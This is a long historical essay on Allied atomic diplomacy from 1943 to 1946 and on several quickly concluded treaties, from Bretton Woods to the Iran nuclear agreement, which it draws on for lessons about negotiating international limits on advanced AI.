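Roosevelt and Churchill put their silence towards the Soviet Union in writing in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), signed on 19 August. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to tell third parties about it "except by mutual consent". A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would manage the partnership. Its six members were Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Vannevar Bush, James Conant, two British representatives and a Canadian minister. They agreed the programme of work, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant.

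Britain and the United States had been quarrelling over access to information since January 1943, but they settled the text of the Quebec Agreement only about four weeks after Churchill outlined its terms to Stimson and Bush in London on 22 July. Both sides wanted the same weapon, and hardly anyone had to approve the deal. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that he could not reveal the agreement to Parliament at the time (Hansard, 1954). The Foreign Secretary and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of British atomic work, knew about it. Clement Attlee, the wartime deputy prime minister, recalled that the War Cabinet heard only that there was some agreement, with no details.

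The clause on third parties had the largest consequences. From then on, Roosevelt needed Churchill's consent to discuss the bomb with Stalin.

### Bohr's proposal and the Hyde Park note

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the project with the British team. He soon concluded that the American and British governments should talk to Stalin about controlling the bomb before they had finished building it. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes the memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945 in which he argued for this. He wrote that any American lead would end, leaving a permanent danger from an arms race. Ordinary controls could not prevent a secret race, so countries would have to open their industry and military preparations to one another, and they would do that only in return for a guarantee of common security. Bohr wanted the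 proposal made while the Soviet Union was still an ally. If the Americans waited until the weapon was nearly ready, their offer would have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

Bohr argued that the first conversations with Stalin need not give anything away, answering the obvious objection that talking to him would help him build a bomb. Each government would only have to explain what it would do if physics, whose outlines were common knowledge, made such a weapon possible.

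Bohr had no official position from which to propose any of this. Oppenheimer described Bohr's attempts in lectures from 1963 and 1964, published in The New York Review of Books. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and came back with a word of encouragement. Churchill met Bohr that May but spent the meeting bickering with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. In August Bohr had a long interview with Roosevelt, which left him "enormously encouraged".

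Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at the President's home at Hyde Park and rejected what they took to be Bohr's idea, that "the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. The note they initialled, the Hyde Park aide-mémoire of 18 September 1944, records this decision and provides for full collaboration between the two countries after the defeat of Japan. Its last paragraph, printed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Tube Alloys was the project's British code name), calls for steps to ensure that Bohr leaks nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

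Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to speak privately to Stalin, not to inform the world. Roosevelt and Churchill had decided the question without consulting the people who could have corrected them. Four days later Roosevelt called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded his embarrassment when the President began to discuss post-war atomic policy, on which Bush had not yet been able to advise him privately. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he couldn't say so because Cherwell was in the room. Bush's own summary of Bohr's ideas was also badly wrong. He believed that they included using the bomb as a threat against Germany and keeping it under Anglo-American control after the war.

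Roosevelt's suspicion of Bohr had little support among the people responsible for security. The next day, Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. But the suspicion ended Bohr's access to the President. The note was kept so secret that, after Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. With *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy, which a trusted officer had flown out.

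This was compartmentalisation applied to foreign policy, and it made the decision quick without making it well informed.

### The summer of 1945

After Roosevelt's death, Bush passed Bohr's memoranda to Stimson, who soon appointed an Interim Committee to advise him and President Truman on the future of atomic energy. Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton sat on it with representatives of the State, War and Navy departments and the White House. A panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the committee. In June the panel recommended that the government talk to its allies before firmly deciding to use the bomb, and on 21 June the committee agreed that the talks should take place at the Potsdam conference in July.

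Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were also worried about how using the bomb would affect later talks. A committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, finished the Franck Report on 11 June. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before observers from many countries. They argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, other governments would not trust its later proposals for international control. Franck took the report to Washington, but Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an aide. A few days later Oppenheimer's panel advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

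Little came of the plan to talk to Stalin. Churchill and James Byrnes, the new Secretary of State, opposed it. At Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon that the United States might use against Japan. Stalin wished him luck. "That was carrying casualness rather far," Oppenheimer said. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so he mainly learned that his allies did not mean to discuss it with him.

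On 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how the project had worked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which reviews the atomic diplomacy of 1944 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI, describes the report's release. Groves, usually the strictest about secrecy, supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set a limit on what people could say in public. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed in 30,000 copies, and it helped Soviet engineers. The Americans had published a good deal of scientific information without asking for anything in return, although Bohr had wanted them to offer it as part of a bargain.

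### Five consultants and seven weeks

The Americans, British and Canadians declared in November 1945 that they wanted international control of atomic energy. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the idea. The United States still had no detailed plan to bring to the commission, and several departments, committees and senators were competing to write one. Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular".

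On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. At their first meeting, a week later, they decided that they needed a plan, and that it would need to be written by people who could give it most of their time. On 23 January they appointed a five-member Board of Consultants. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electric power agency. The other members were Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

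The consultants finished on 16 March, 52 days after their appointment. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes their work. They worked on the problem almost full-time, with unlimited access to the facts. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and spent days questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists. Their views differed widely at first, and they soon decided that they could at most list several options without recommending any. But after a month of studying the facts together, they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. From 25 February they met almost continuously to write it. Acheson's committee saw a draft about ten days later, and discussed that draft and a second one with the consultants before the final text.

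The result, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, argues that inspection alone would fail because inspectors could not keep up with national programmes they did not run. It therefore proposes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. With a licence, countries could still do research and run power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its territory if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by one year. The Americans could go on making bombs for a period the consultants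 did not specify.

The board had two of the four features of wartime-pace diplomacy, full-time staff and first call on government resources, and it is good evidence that both help. It also made a mistake that a slower process might have caught. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that power stations could use it but bomb-makers could not without a large effort. Other scientists doubted the idea as soon as they read it. Twelve days after the board's report was published, a State Department press release (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 9 April 1946) announced that Groves had brought leading project scientists together to examine the question. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the idea a gamble whose failure people could plausibly have foreseen.

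A more serious limit is that all five consultants were American. They believed that other people would reach a similar agreement if they went through a similar process, but they left it to the United Nations to determine what other governments would accept.

### What Baruch changed, and how Moscow replied

In March, Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who knew little about atomic energy, and Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He spent almost three months revising it, considerably longer than the board had taken to write it. On 14 June 1946 he opened with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days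 later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Limited disclosure of information, then control of raw materials | A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified stage | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
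| Mining and refining | The international authority | Private industry, under inspection or licence | Not under international ownership |
| Penalties | None specified | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not discussed | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

Gosling notes that the consultants had deliberately left out penalties and the veto. Baruch insisted on addressing both, and the veto became the main point of dispute. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought it was the wrong issue to press. They pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it even if it had vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

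Wallace had a better objection, to the order of the steps. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's files to follow the Soviet side that autumn. On 12 October a scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose any verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov, who was in New York, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. He answered another request, about an American draft on general arms reductions, in one day.

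The delegation could reach its head of government very quickly, but the talks still failed because Stalin was using them to improve his public position and probably did not want an agreement. The Americans were not trying very hard either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

The commission had to report by the end of the year, and in late December it voted on a text that included Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the total of twelve matches the commission's membership. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, its abstention was enough to defeat it. The deadline had forced a vote without bringing the two sides closer, and in March 1947 the Council asked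 for a second report.

### Why the talks failed

Historians mostly doubt that Stalin, who had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, would have accepted any form of international control in 1946. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Stalin's refusal was therefore partly a judgment about the Americans. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

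If Stalin would have refused any plan, Baruch's terms matter less than his critics believed. Historians also disagree about how much Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal report. OSTI's *international control*, an Energy Department history, describes one major change, on enforcement, to a plan he otherwise accepted "largely as his own". Gregg Herken, whose book Zaidi and Dafoe recommend above all others, treats Baruch's version as distinctly more hawkish, and Shane Maddock argues that Baruch may have designed it as a propaganda ploy. The original report was milder but would have met some of the same resistance, because it also let the United States keep its bombs until a late stage and required foreigners to work inside the Soviet Union, which Stalin opposed.

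People have similarly disagreed about how generous the United States was. John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman weakened his bargaining position by committing the United States to international control in late 1945, before getting anything in return. Wallace thought the United States was asking for nearly everything first. Both can be right, since a general promise to share may raise expectations that the detailed terms then disappoint.

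Agreeing on the order of controls and disarmament would have been difficult even with friendlier negotiators. Only one side had the bomb, so whoever took the first serious step would be exposed until the other followed. Inspection made this worse. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one country may reveal enough to endanger the other. Inspectors who located Soviet atomic plants would also have identified targets for American bombers. The United States also had reason to hide how few bombs it had. In January 1946 it had about seven, while one of its military plans assumed 196. Truman himself did not know the number, and was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

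Wartime secrecy is the hardest explanation to judge, because nobody tried what Bohr proposed. In its favour, Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima, so his mind may have been less settled in 1944. But he regarded scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract secrets, and an early approach would not have changed his hostility to inspection. Oppenheimer believed Bohr had been right, but he admired Bohr and had taken part in the events. Secrecy's damage in Washington is better documented. Officials who might have spent 1944 working out a plan did not know there was anything to plan for, and most proposals before 1946 took little account of how Moscow would respond.

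Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. This is persuasive for 1946, when the sides were already far apart, but less certain for 1944. Their list of circumstances that might have produced an agreement includes Stalin's death and equal military strength, but not an early approach of the kind Bohr wanted.

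### Building first and negotiating later

The bomb became harder for the United States to give up once it had one. As American troops went home, military leaders wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and to gain influence from it, although Bush and Conant had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The American bomb also gave Stalin a reason to hurry. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

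The case for negotiating early has a weakness, however. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments took the radical proposals of 1946 seriously because everyone had seen the danger at Hiroshima and a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics. Bohr could appeal neither to the public nor to a visible catastrophe, and depended on persuading Roosevelt and Churchill. The campaigners who now call for a Baruch Plan for AI are in much the same position, but they have the advantage that no government yet has a superintelligence to surrender. A limit that applies to both sides from the same day would avoid part of the quarrel over who moves first, although it would not stop the side that thinks it is ahead from wanting to stay ahead.

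Besides private ownership and harder verification, Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than the bomb. AI already has great economic value, and its military value has no obvious limit, whereas a country that is sure it can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They think American policy would probably have been different if Roosevelt had lived, for example, but Craig and Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. One case cannot establish how often late negotiations fail, or whether an early one would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning from particular decisions instead of from the outcome. If so, the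 Board of Consultants may be more useful to a negotiator than the vote that followed. Its five members disagreed, but they produced a detailed common text in 52 days. Nobody knows whether three Americans and three Soviet scientists could have done the same, because neither government asked them to try.

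## Negotiations that were finished quickly

In 1958 the American and Soviet governments asked their scientists to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva and agreed on a report in seven weeks, about as long as the Board of Consultants had taken. The treaty took another five years, but the three governments that wrote it finished their last round of talks in eleven days.

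A few other negotiations have gone as fast. The table compares four of them with two technical negotiations that took 11 and 20 months, and with START I, the treaty that first cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, which took nine years. Preparation time is measured from the first serious proposal or talks on the subject, and a different starting point would change several of the figures.

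| Negotiation | Time at the table | Preparation | Parties | Delegations | Secluded | Left out to get agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods, 1944 | 3 weeks | 2 years | 44 countries | About 730 people in all | Yes, in a mountain hotel | Trade rules; Britain's wartime debts |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 11 days | 5 years | 3 countries | 10 in the American party; 24 people at one full session | No | Underground tests; inspections; a non-aggression pact |
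| Camp David, 1978 | 13 days | 10 months | Egypt and Israel, with an American mediator | Three leaders with small teams | Yes, at a presidential retreat | Jerusalem; the final status of the West Bank and Gaza |
| Dayton, 1995 | 3 weeks | 3 years of failed peace plans, then 3 months of shuttle diplomacy | Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, with mediators | Three presidents with their teams | Yes, on an air base | The town of Brčko; Kosovo |
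| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | 20 months | 10 years | 7 countries and the European Union | No firm figure | Only the early secret talks | Missiles; Iran's allied militias |
| New START, 2010 | 11 months | 15 years of practice under START I | 2 countries | No firm figure | No | Short-range nuclear weapons; stored warheads |
| START I, 1991 | 9 years, with breaks | 12 years of earlier arms talks | 2 countries | No firm figure | No | Missile defence; most limits on sea-launched cruise missiles |

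### Bretton Woods

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met in a New Hampshire hotel to design the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The National WWII Museum counts 730 people in a hotel with 234 rooms. Much of the text they discussed had been written before the conference. John Maynard Keynes had written a plan for Britain and Harry Dexter White one for the United States Treasury. British and American officials met nine times in Washington in the autumn of 1943, continued their talks by mail and cable, and published a Joint Statement in April 1944.

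The Joint Statement resolved most of the disputes over the fund, though not how freely a member could draw on it, and the Americans, British and Canadians took it to the Bretton Woods conference as a common position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* therefore goes too far in describing two years of exchanges that never led to agreement. The World Bank credits the conference's success to these years of planning, but the Joint Statement did not cover the bank. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *The Bretton Woods Project*, delegates arrived fairly confident about the fund and uncertain about the bank, yet they agreed on both in the same three weeks.

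American power also made the conference quick. The United States held more than 60% of the world's gold reserves, and most of the other countries had little choice but to accept what the three English-speaking governments had worked out. The quotas, which set how much each member would pay in and could draw out, are an example. In April 1943 White asked a Treasury economist for a formula based on gold, trade and national income, but told him in advance that the United States should get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. The economist tried dozens of combinations over four days and still could not get France below China. The Treasury later raised China's figure by hand. Washington and Beijing could also agree to hide a political ranking behind a technical formula, but neither could impose one on the other.

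The delegates had a fixed end date because the hotel wanted its rooms back. They overran it by three days, and the owners let them stay only after senior American officials pleaded with them. The delegates left rules on trade for later. The Soviet Union signed the agreements but never joined either institution.

### The test ban

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested. President Eisenhower's government was divided over whether it could detect cheating, so he, the British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev referred the question to a meeting of scientists, the Conference of Experts. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for American intelligence officers, the Western side insisted on a purely technical agenda. The Soviet delegates spent two days trying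 to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and accepted the technical agenda.

The experts then discussed the detection methods one at a time (sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals) and agreed on what each could detect before they designed a network. When the Soviet side presented optimistic theoretical ranges for the acoustic method, three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations of nuclear tests and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. The Soviet delegates accepted this result almost unchanged. They were slower to accept air-sampling flights, which could also be used for spying, and apparently waited several weeks for permission from Moscow.

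The two sides also disagreed about the number of listening posts. The West wanted about 650 around the world to tell an underground explosion of one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union wanted 100. The Western delegation then suggested designing the network for five kilotons. For that, the West wanted between 160 and 170 posts and the Soviet Union 130. The Soviet Union accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that only a visit to the site could explain.

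The experts agreed in principle that such visits were necessary. Burr and Montford (2003) point out in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the experts' report was vague about who would staff the posts and how to decide on an inspection. Those were political questions, and governments argued about them for the next five years.

The report's one immediate effect was a halt to testing. The day after the experts finished it, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the three nuclear powers negotiated a permanent ban. Moscow accepted, and the halt lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. It was the fastest agreement in this history, but it was fragile. All three countries hurried through a last series of tests in September and October 1958, before it began, and Khrushchev ended it in September 1961 by testing again.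 Announcing a future halt to large AI training runs would probably cause a similar rush beforehand.

The treaty banning all tests stalled over inspections. New American data seemed to show that the experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake. The data later proved misleading, but by then they had weakened the technical agreement. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to banning everything except small underground tests, which a moratorium would cover. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement.

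Under President Kennedy, the two sides argued mostly about how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans started at 20 and came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union usually offered three, refused any from late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. A misunderstanding made matters worse after the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviet side thought he had said two to four. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes how Khrushchev then wrote to accept this "offer", and Kennedy had to tell him that Dean had not made it.

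Khrushchev objected to having inspectors at all, so the disagreement went beyond the small gap between three and five. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this dilemma, in which monitoring that reassures one side exposes the other.

### Eleven days in Moscow

A ban that left out underground tests would avoid the problem, because other tests could be detected without inspectors on Soviet territory. The Americans had suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and in August 1962 they and the British presented a full draft of a limited ban in Geneva, alongside their draft of a comprehensive one. Khrushchev rejected the limited ban. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, relations improved through secret messages among the three leaders, a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June 1963, and an agreement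 the same month on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev said that a limited ban was feasible.

The Americans were well prepared for the talks. By 13 June they had chosen the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman to lead their team and set up a group of senior officials, with a general representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to prepare his material, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Harriman took nine people to Moscow, including experienced treaty drafters, a White House official and the seismologist Frank Press. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* reports that a British diplomat, Duncan Wilson, later told an American colleague that the strength of this team had stunned London. Wilson said the Americans had concentrated on the talks for a month, while the British lead, Lord Hailsham, had "hardly more than a couple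 of hours of briefing". Britain could manage with so little preparation because, as Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Macmillan had promised to have Hailsham support the Americans on any point of disagreement.

Khrushchev opened the talks on Monday 15 July by withdrawing even the two or three inspections he had offered. Harriman and Hailsham saw no point in arguing, so they recorded that they would prefer a full ban and moved on to the limited one, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Americans had another sign that a full ban would not be agreed. Carl Kaysen, the White House official on the team, remembered telephoning the Soviet geophysicists they knew and getting no answer, as Kimball and Boese quote him in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

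On Tuesday the delegations compared drafts. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman reported that Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, accepted several American and British clauses unchanged but wanted to drop two. One allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as large engineering projects, if all three countries agreed. The other allowed a country to withdraw from the treaty. Harriman cared more about the withdrawal clause, because without it the Senate might attach its own reservations. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, a ten-person drafting committee met on Wednesday morning. The same day the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in return for the withdrawal clause. The rest of the treaty was essentially the draft from the previous August.

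The negotiators spent much of the remaining time on other subjects. Gromyko also wanted a non-aggression pact, but eventually agreed that the test ban did not depend on it. Harriman dropped his proposals on the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviet side showed no interest. The American delegation could reach Kennedy quickly. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* describes a White House meeting at which an adviser passed on Kaysen's objection to a phrase. Kaysen had raised it by telephone from Moscow, where the delegation was holding up its session to wait for instructions.

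The three governments initialled the treaty on 25 July. Kimball and Boese count ten days of negotiation. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives twelve, which fits the delegations' arrival on 14 July. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, gives 21 days up to the signing on 5 August.

The treaty nearly ended the superpowers' contribution to radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban, because it ended the most visible and frightening tests. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered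 into force.

### Iran and the physicists' channel

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The talks are a useful comparison for AI because the delegations had to agree on detailed technical limits that inspectors could check.

*The Rise and Fall of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* counts twelve years of negotiations, starting in 2003. Richard Nephew, a member of the American team, said in The National's *The art of the Iran deal* (2026) that these were on-and-off contacts, mostly through European governments, and that the process behind the back-channel talks began in 2011 and 2012 with messages through Oman. Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015) dates higher-level secret talks to March 2013,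 three months before Iran elected a more moderate president. An interim agreement followed that November. The final agreement came 20 months later, after several missed deadlines.

The American Secretary of State, John Kerry, and the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, led the main talks. Open Nuclear Network's *Learning from the JCPOA Experience* argues that this mattered because both had the political authority to make hard decisions themselves. Neither was a nuclear expert, however, and early in 2015 a separate technical channel opened between Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Moniz was a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Salehi had earned his doctorate. In an interview summarised by MEMRI, Salehi claimed that the Americans appointed Moniz at his request, within hours.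 This is his own account, though Al-Monitor also describes the two men as leading the technical track.

The American side had a target that made the technical work manageable. It wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke the agreement. This "breakout time" is roughly the enrichment work still needed for a bomb, given the work already done on Iran's stockpile, divided by its centrifuges' monthly output. If a bomb takes 100 units of work, the stockpile already represents 40, and the centrifuges do ten a month, breakout takes six months. Cutting the centrifuges' output to five units a month raises breakout time to twelve months. So does cutting output to 7.5 units and shrinking the stockpile until it represents only ten. A delegation that knows this can give way on centrifuges and ask for a smaller stockpile. The final agreement let Iran enrich uranium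 with about 5,000 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

Real calculations were much harder, and the American negotiators relied on the national laboratories for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that for a possible new agreement, experts at these laboratories would do the important modelling in the United States, with methods they had been developing for more than a decade. It also wants technical experts at the negotiations, including people who know how to turn enriched uranium into a weapon.

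In Geneva in 1958, the experts designed a detection system before their governments agreed on how much risk of cheating they would accept. In the Iran talks, the Americans chose an acceptable risk first, and the physicists could work out which combinations of limits would keep the risk to that level. AI negotiators do not yet have a quantity like breakout time. They could count chips or measure computing power, but nobody knows how to convert either reliably into the number of months a country would need to build a dangerous system.

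The agreement did not last long in its original form. It left out Iran's missiles and allied militias, and many of its limits would expire after ten or fifteen years. Critics attacked both points, and President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *Key JCPOA Negotiator Talks Prospects for New Deal* (Chaffee, 2025) reports a later interview in which Moniz set out what a new agreement would need. Iran would want a secure supply of nuclear fuel and investment in a peaceful programme, and the Americans would want high confidence that Iran had no secret programme.

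By spring 2026 the two countries were talking again, after another conflict and a ceasefire. Nephew contrasted these talks with the ten years of contacts before 2015. The technical questions, however, were much the same. The Exchange Monitor (2026), following a report by Axios, described a group chosen to join the talks and deal with enrichment limits, the disposal of nuclear material and verification.

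### Camp David and Dayton

American mediators have twice got a quick agreement by shutting leaders away together. In September 1978 President Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to his retreat at Camp David and kept the press out. Sadat and Begin got on so badly that they hardly met after the first few days, so American officials took a single draft to each side in turn and collected objections. They rewrote it more than twenty times.

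After thirteen days the leaders signed two frameworks. The framework for peace between Egypt and Israel was specific and led to a treaty that is still in force, though negotiating it took six months instead of the intended three. The framework for the West Bank and Gaza was vague and produced little. Begin and Carter soon disagreed even about how long Begin had promised to stop building settlements.

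The Dayton talks had more preparation. By the time the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia arrived at an Ohio air base in November 1995, their governments had accepted the main principles of a settlement, and a ceasefire was in place. NATO air strikes and Croatian and Bosnian offensives had also weakened the Bosnian Serbs, for whom the Serbian president negotiated. The talks still nearly collapsed over the town of Brčko before the parties agreed to let arbitrators decide its future, which took until 1999. The talks did not deal with Kosovo, where war broke out in 1998.

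Seclusion probably helped at both meetings, since the leaders could discuss concessions without the press reporting them the next day. But the United States could also offer the parties aid and security guarantees, or threaten to withhold them, and no mediator has that kind of influence over Washington and Beijing.

### START I and New START

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an example of what a ban on superintelligence might look like, cites START I as the product of nine years of intermittent negotiation. The talks opened in 1982. The Soviet delegation left at the end of 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and stayed away for more than a year. The Soviet Union had four leaders during the negotiation and spent much of it trying to stop President Reagan's plans for missile defence. The final treaty defined the weapons it covered in detail and let each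 side inspect the other's bases.

The United States and Russia negotiated New START, the replacement for START I, in about eleven months. By then they had fifteen years of experience with START I's definitions and inspections, so they could concentrate on changing them. They still missed their deadline, and inspections stopped when START I expired in December 2009, four months before the presidents signed New START.

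This pair supports the idea that preparation saves time, because the countries and the subject were nearly the same. But START I also followed twelve years of talks on strategic weapons. The useful inheritance was a working system with trained inspectors, which years of discussion alone had not produced.

### Failures, and a biased sample

All seven negotiations in the table ended in agreement, so they are a biased sample. People remember famous treaties and look for what they have in common. If ninety of a hundred well-prepared negotiations had failed, someone who studied only the ten successes would still think preparation was the cause.

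One of the failures was at Camp David in July 2000, when President Clinton brought the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat there for two weeks. They had the same seclusion as Begin and Sadat, about the same amount of time, and seven years of earlier agreements and talks to build on. They tried to settle the whole conflict, including Jerusalem, borders and refugees, and left without an agreement. Arafat had warned beforehand that the two sides were not ready. The summit could be called well prepared because of the seven years of talks, or badly prepared because of the warning, so it is too easy to choose whichever description fits the result.

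The June 2018 summit between Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un produced a weak text in a day, after about three months of preparation. North Korea promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the two leaders did not define this, set a date or provide for inspections. Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended early with no agreement. The Carnegie Endowment praises the inclusion of technical experts in the American delegation as a precedent for Iran, but the experts could not make up for the lack of agreement on what denuclearisation meant.

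A failed summit can still be useful. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at short notice in Reykjavik in October 1986, and in two days they nearly agreed to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The talks failed over missile defence, but each side had learned what the other might concede, which helped the two countries ban medium-range missiles the next year and later finish START I.

These failures suggest that narrowing a treaty's subject is more important than years of preparation, though the evidence is thin because every treaty leaves something out. The clearest case is the test ban, for which Harriman had drafts of a comprehensive and a limited treaty and the same team to negotiate both in the same talks. Khrushchev rejected the comprehensive ban on the first day, and the delegations finished the limited one ten days later.

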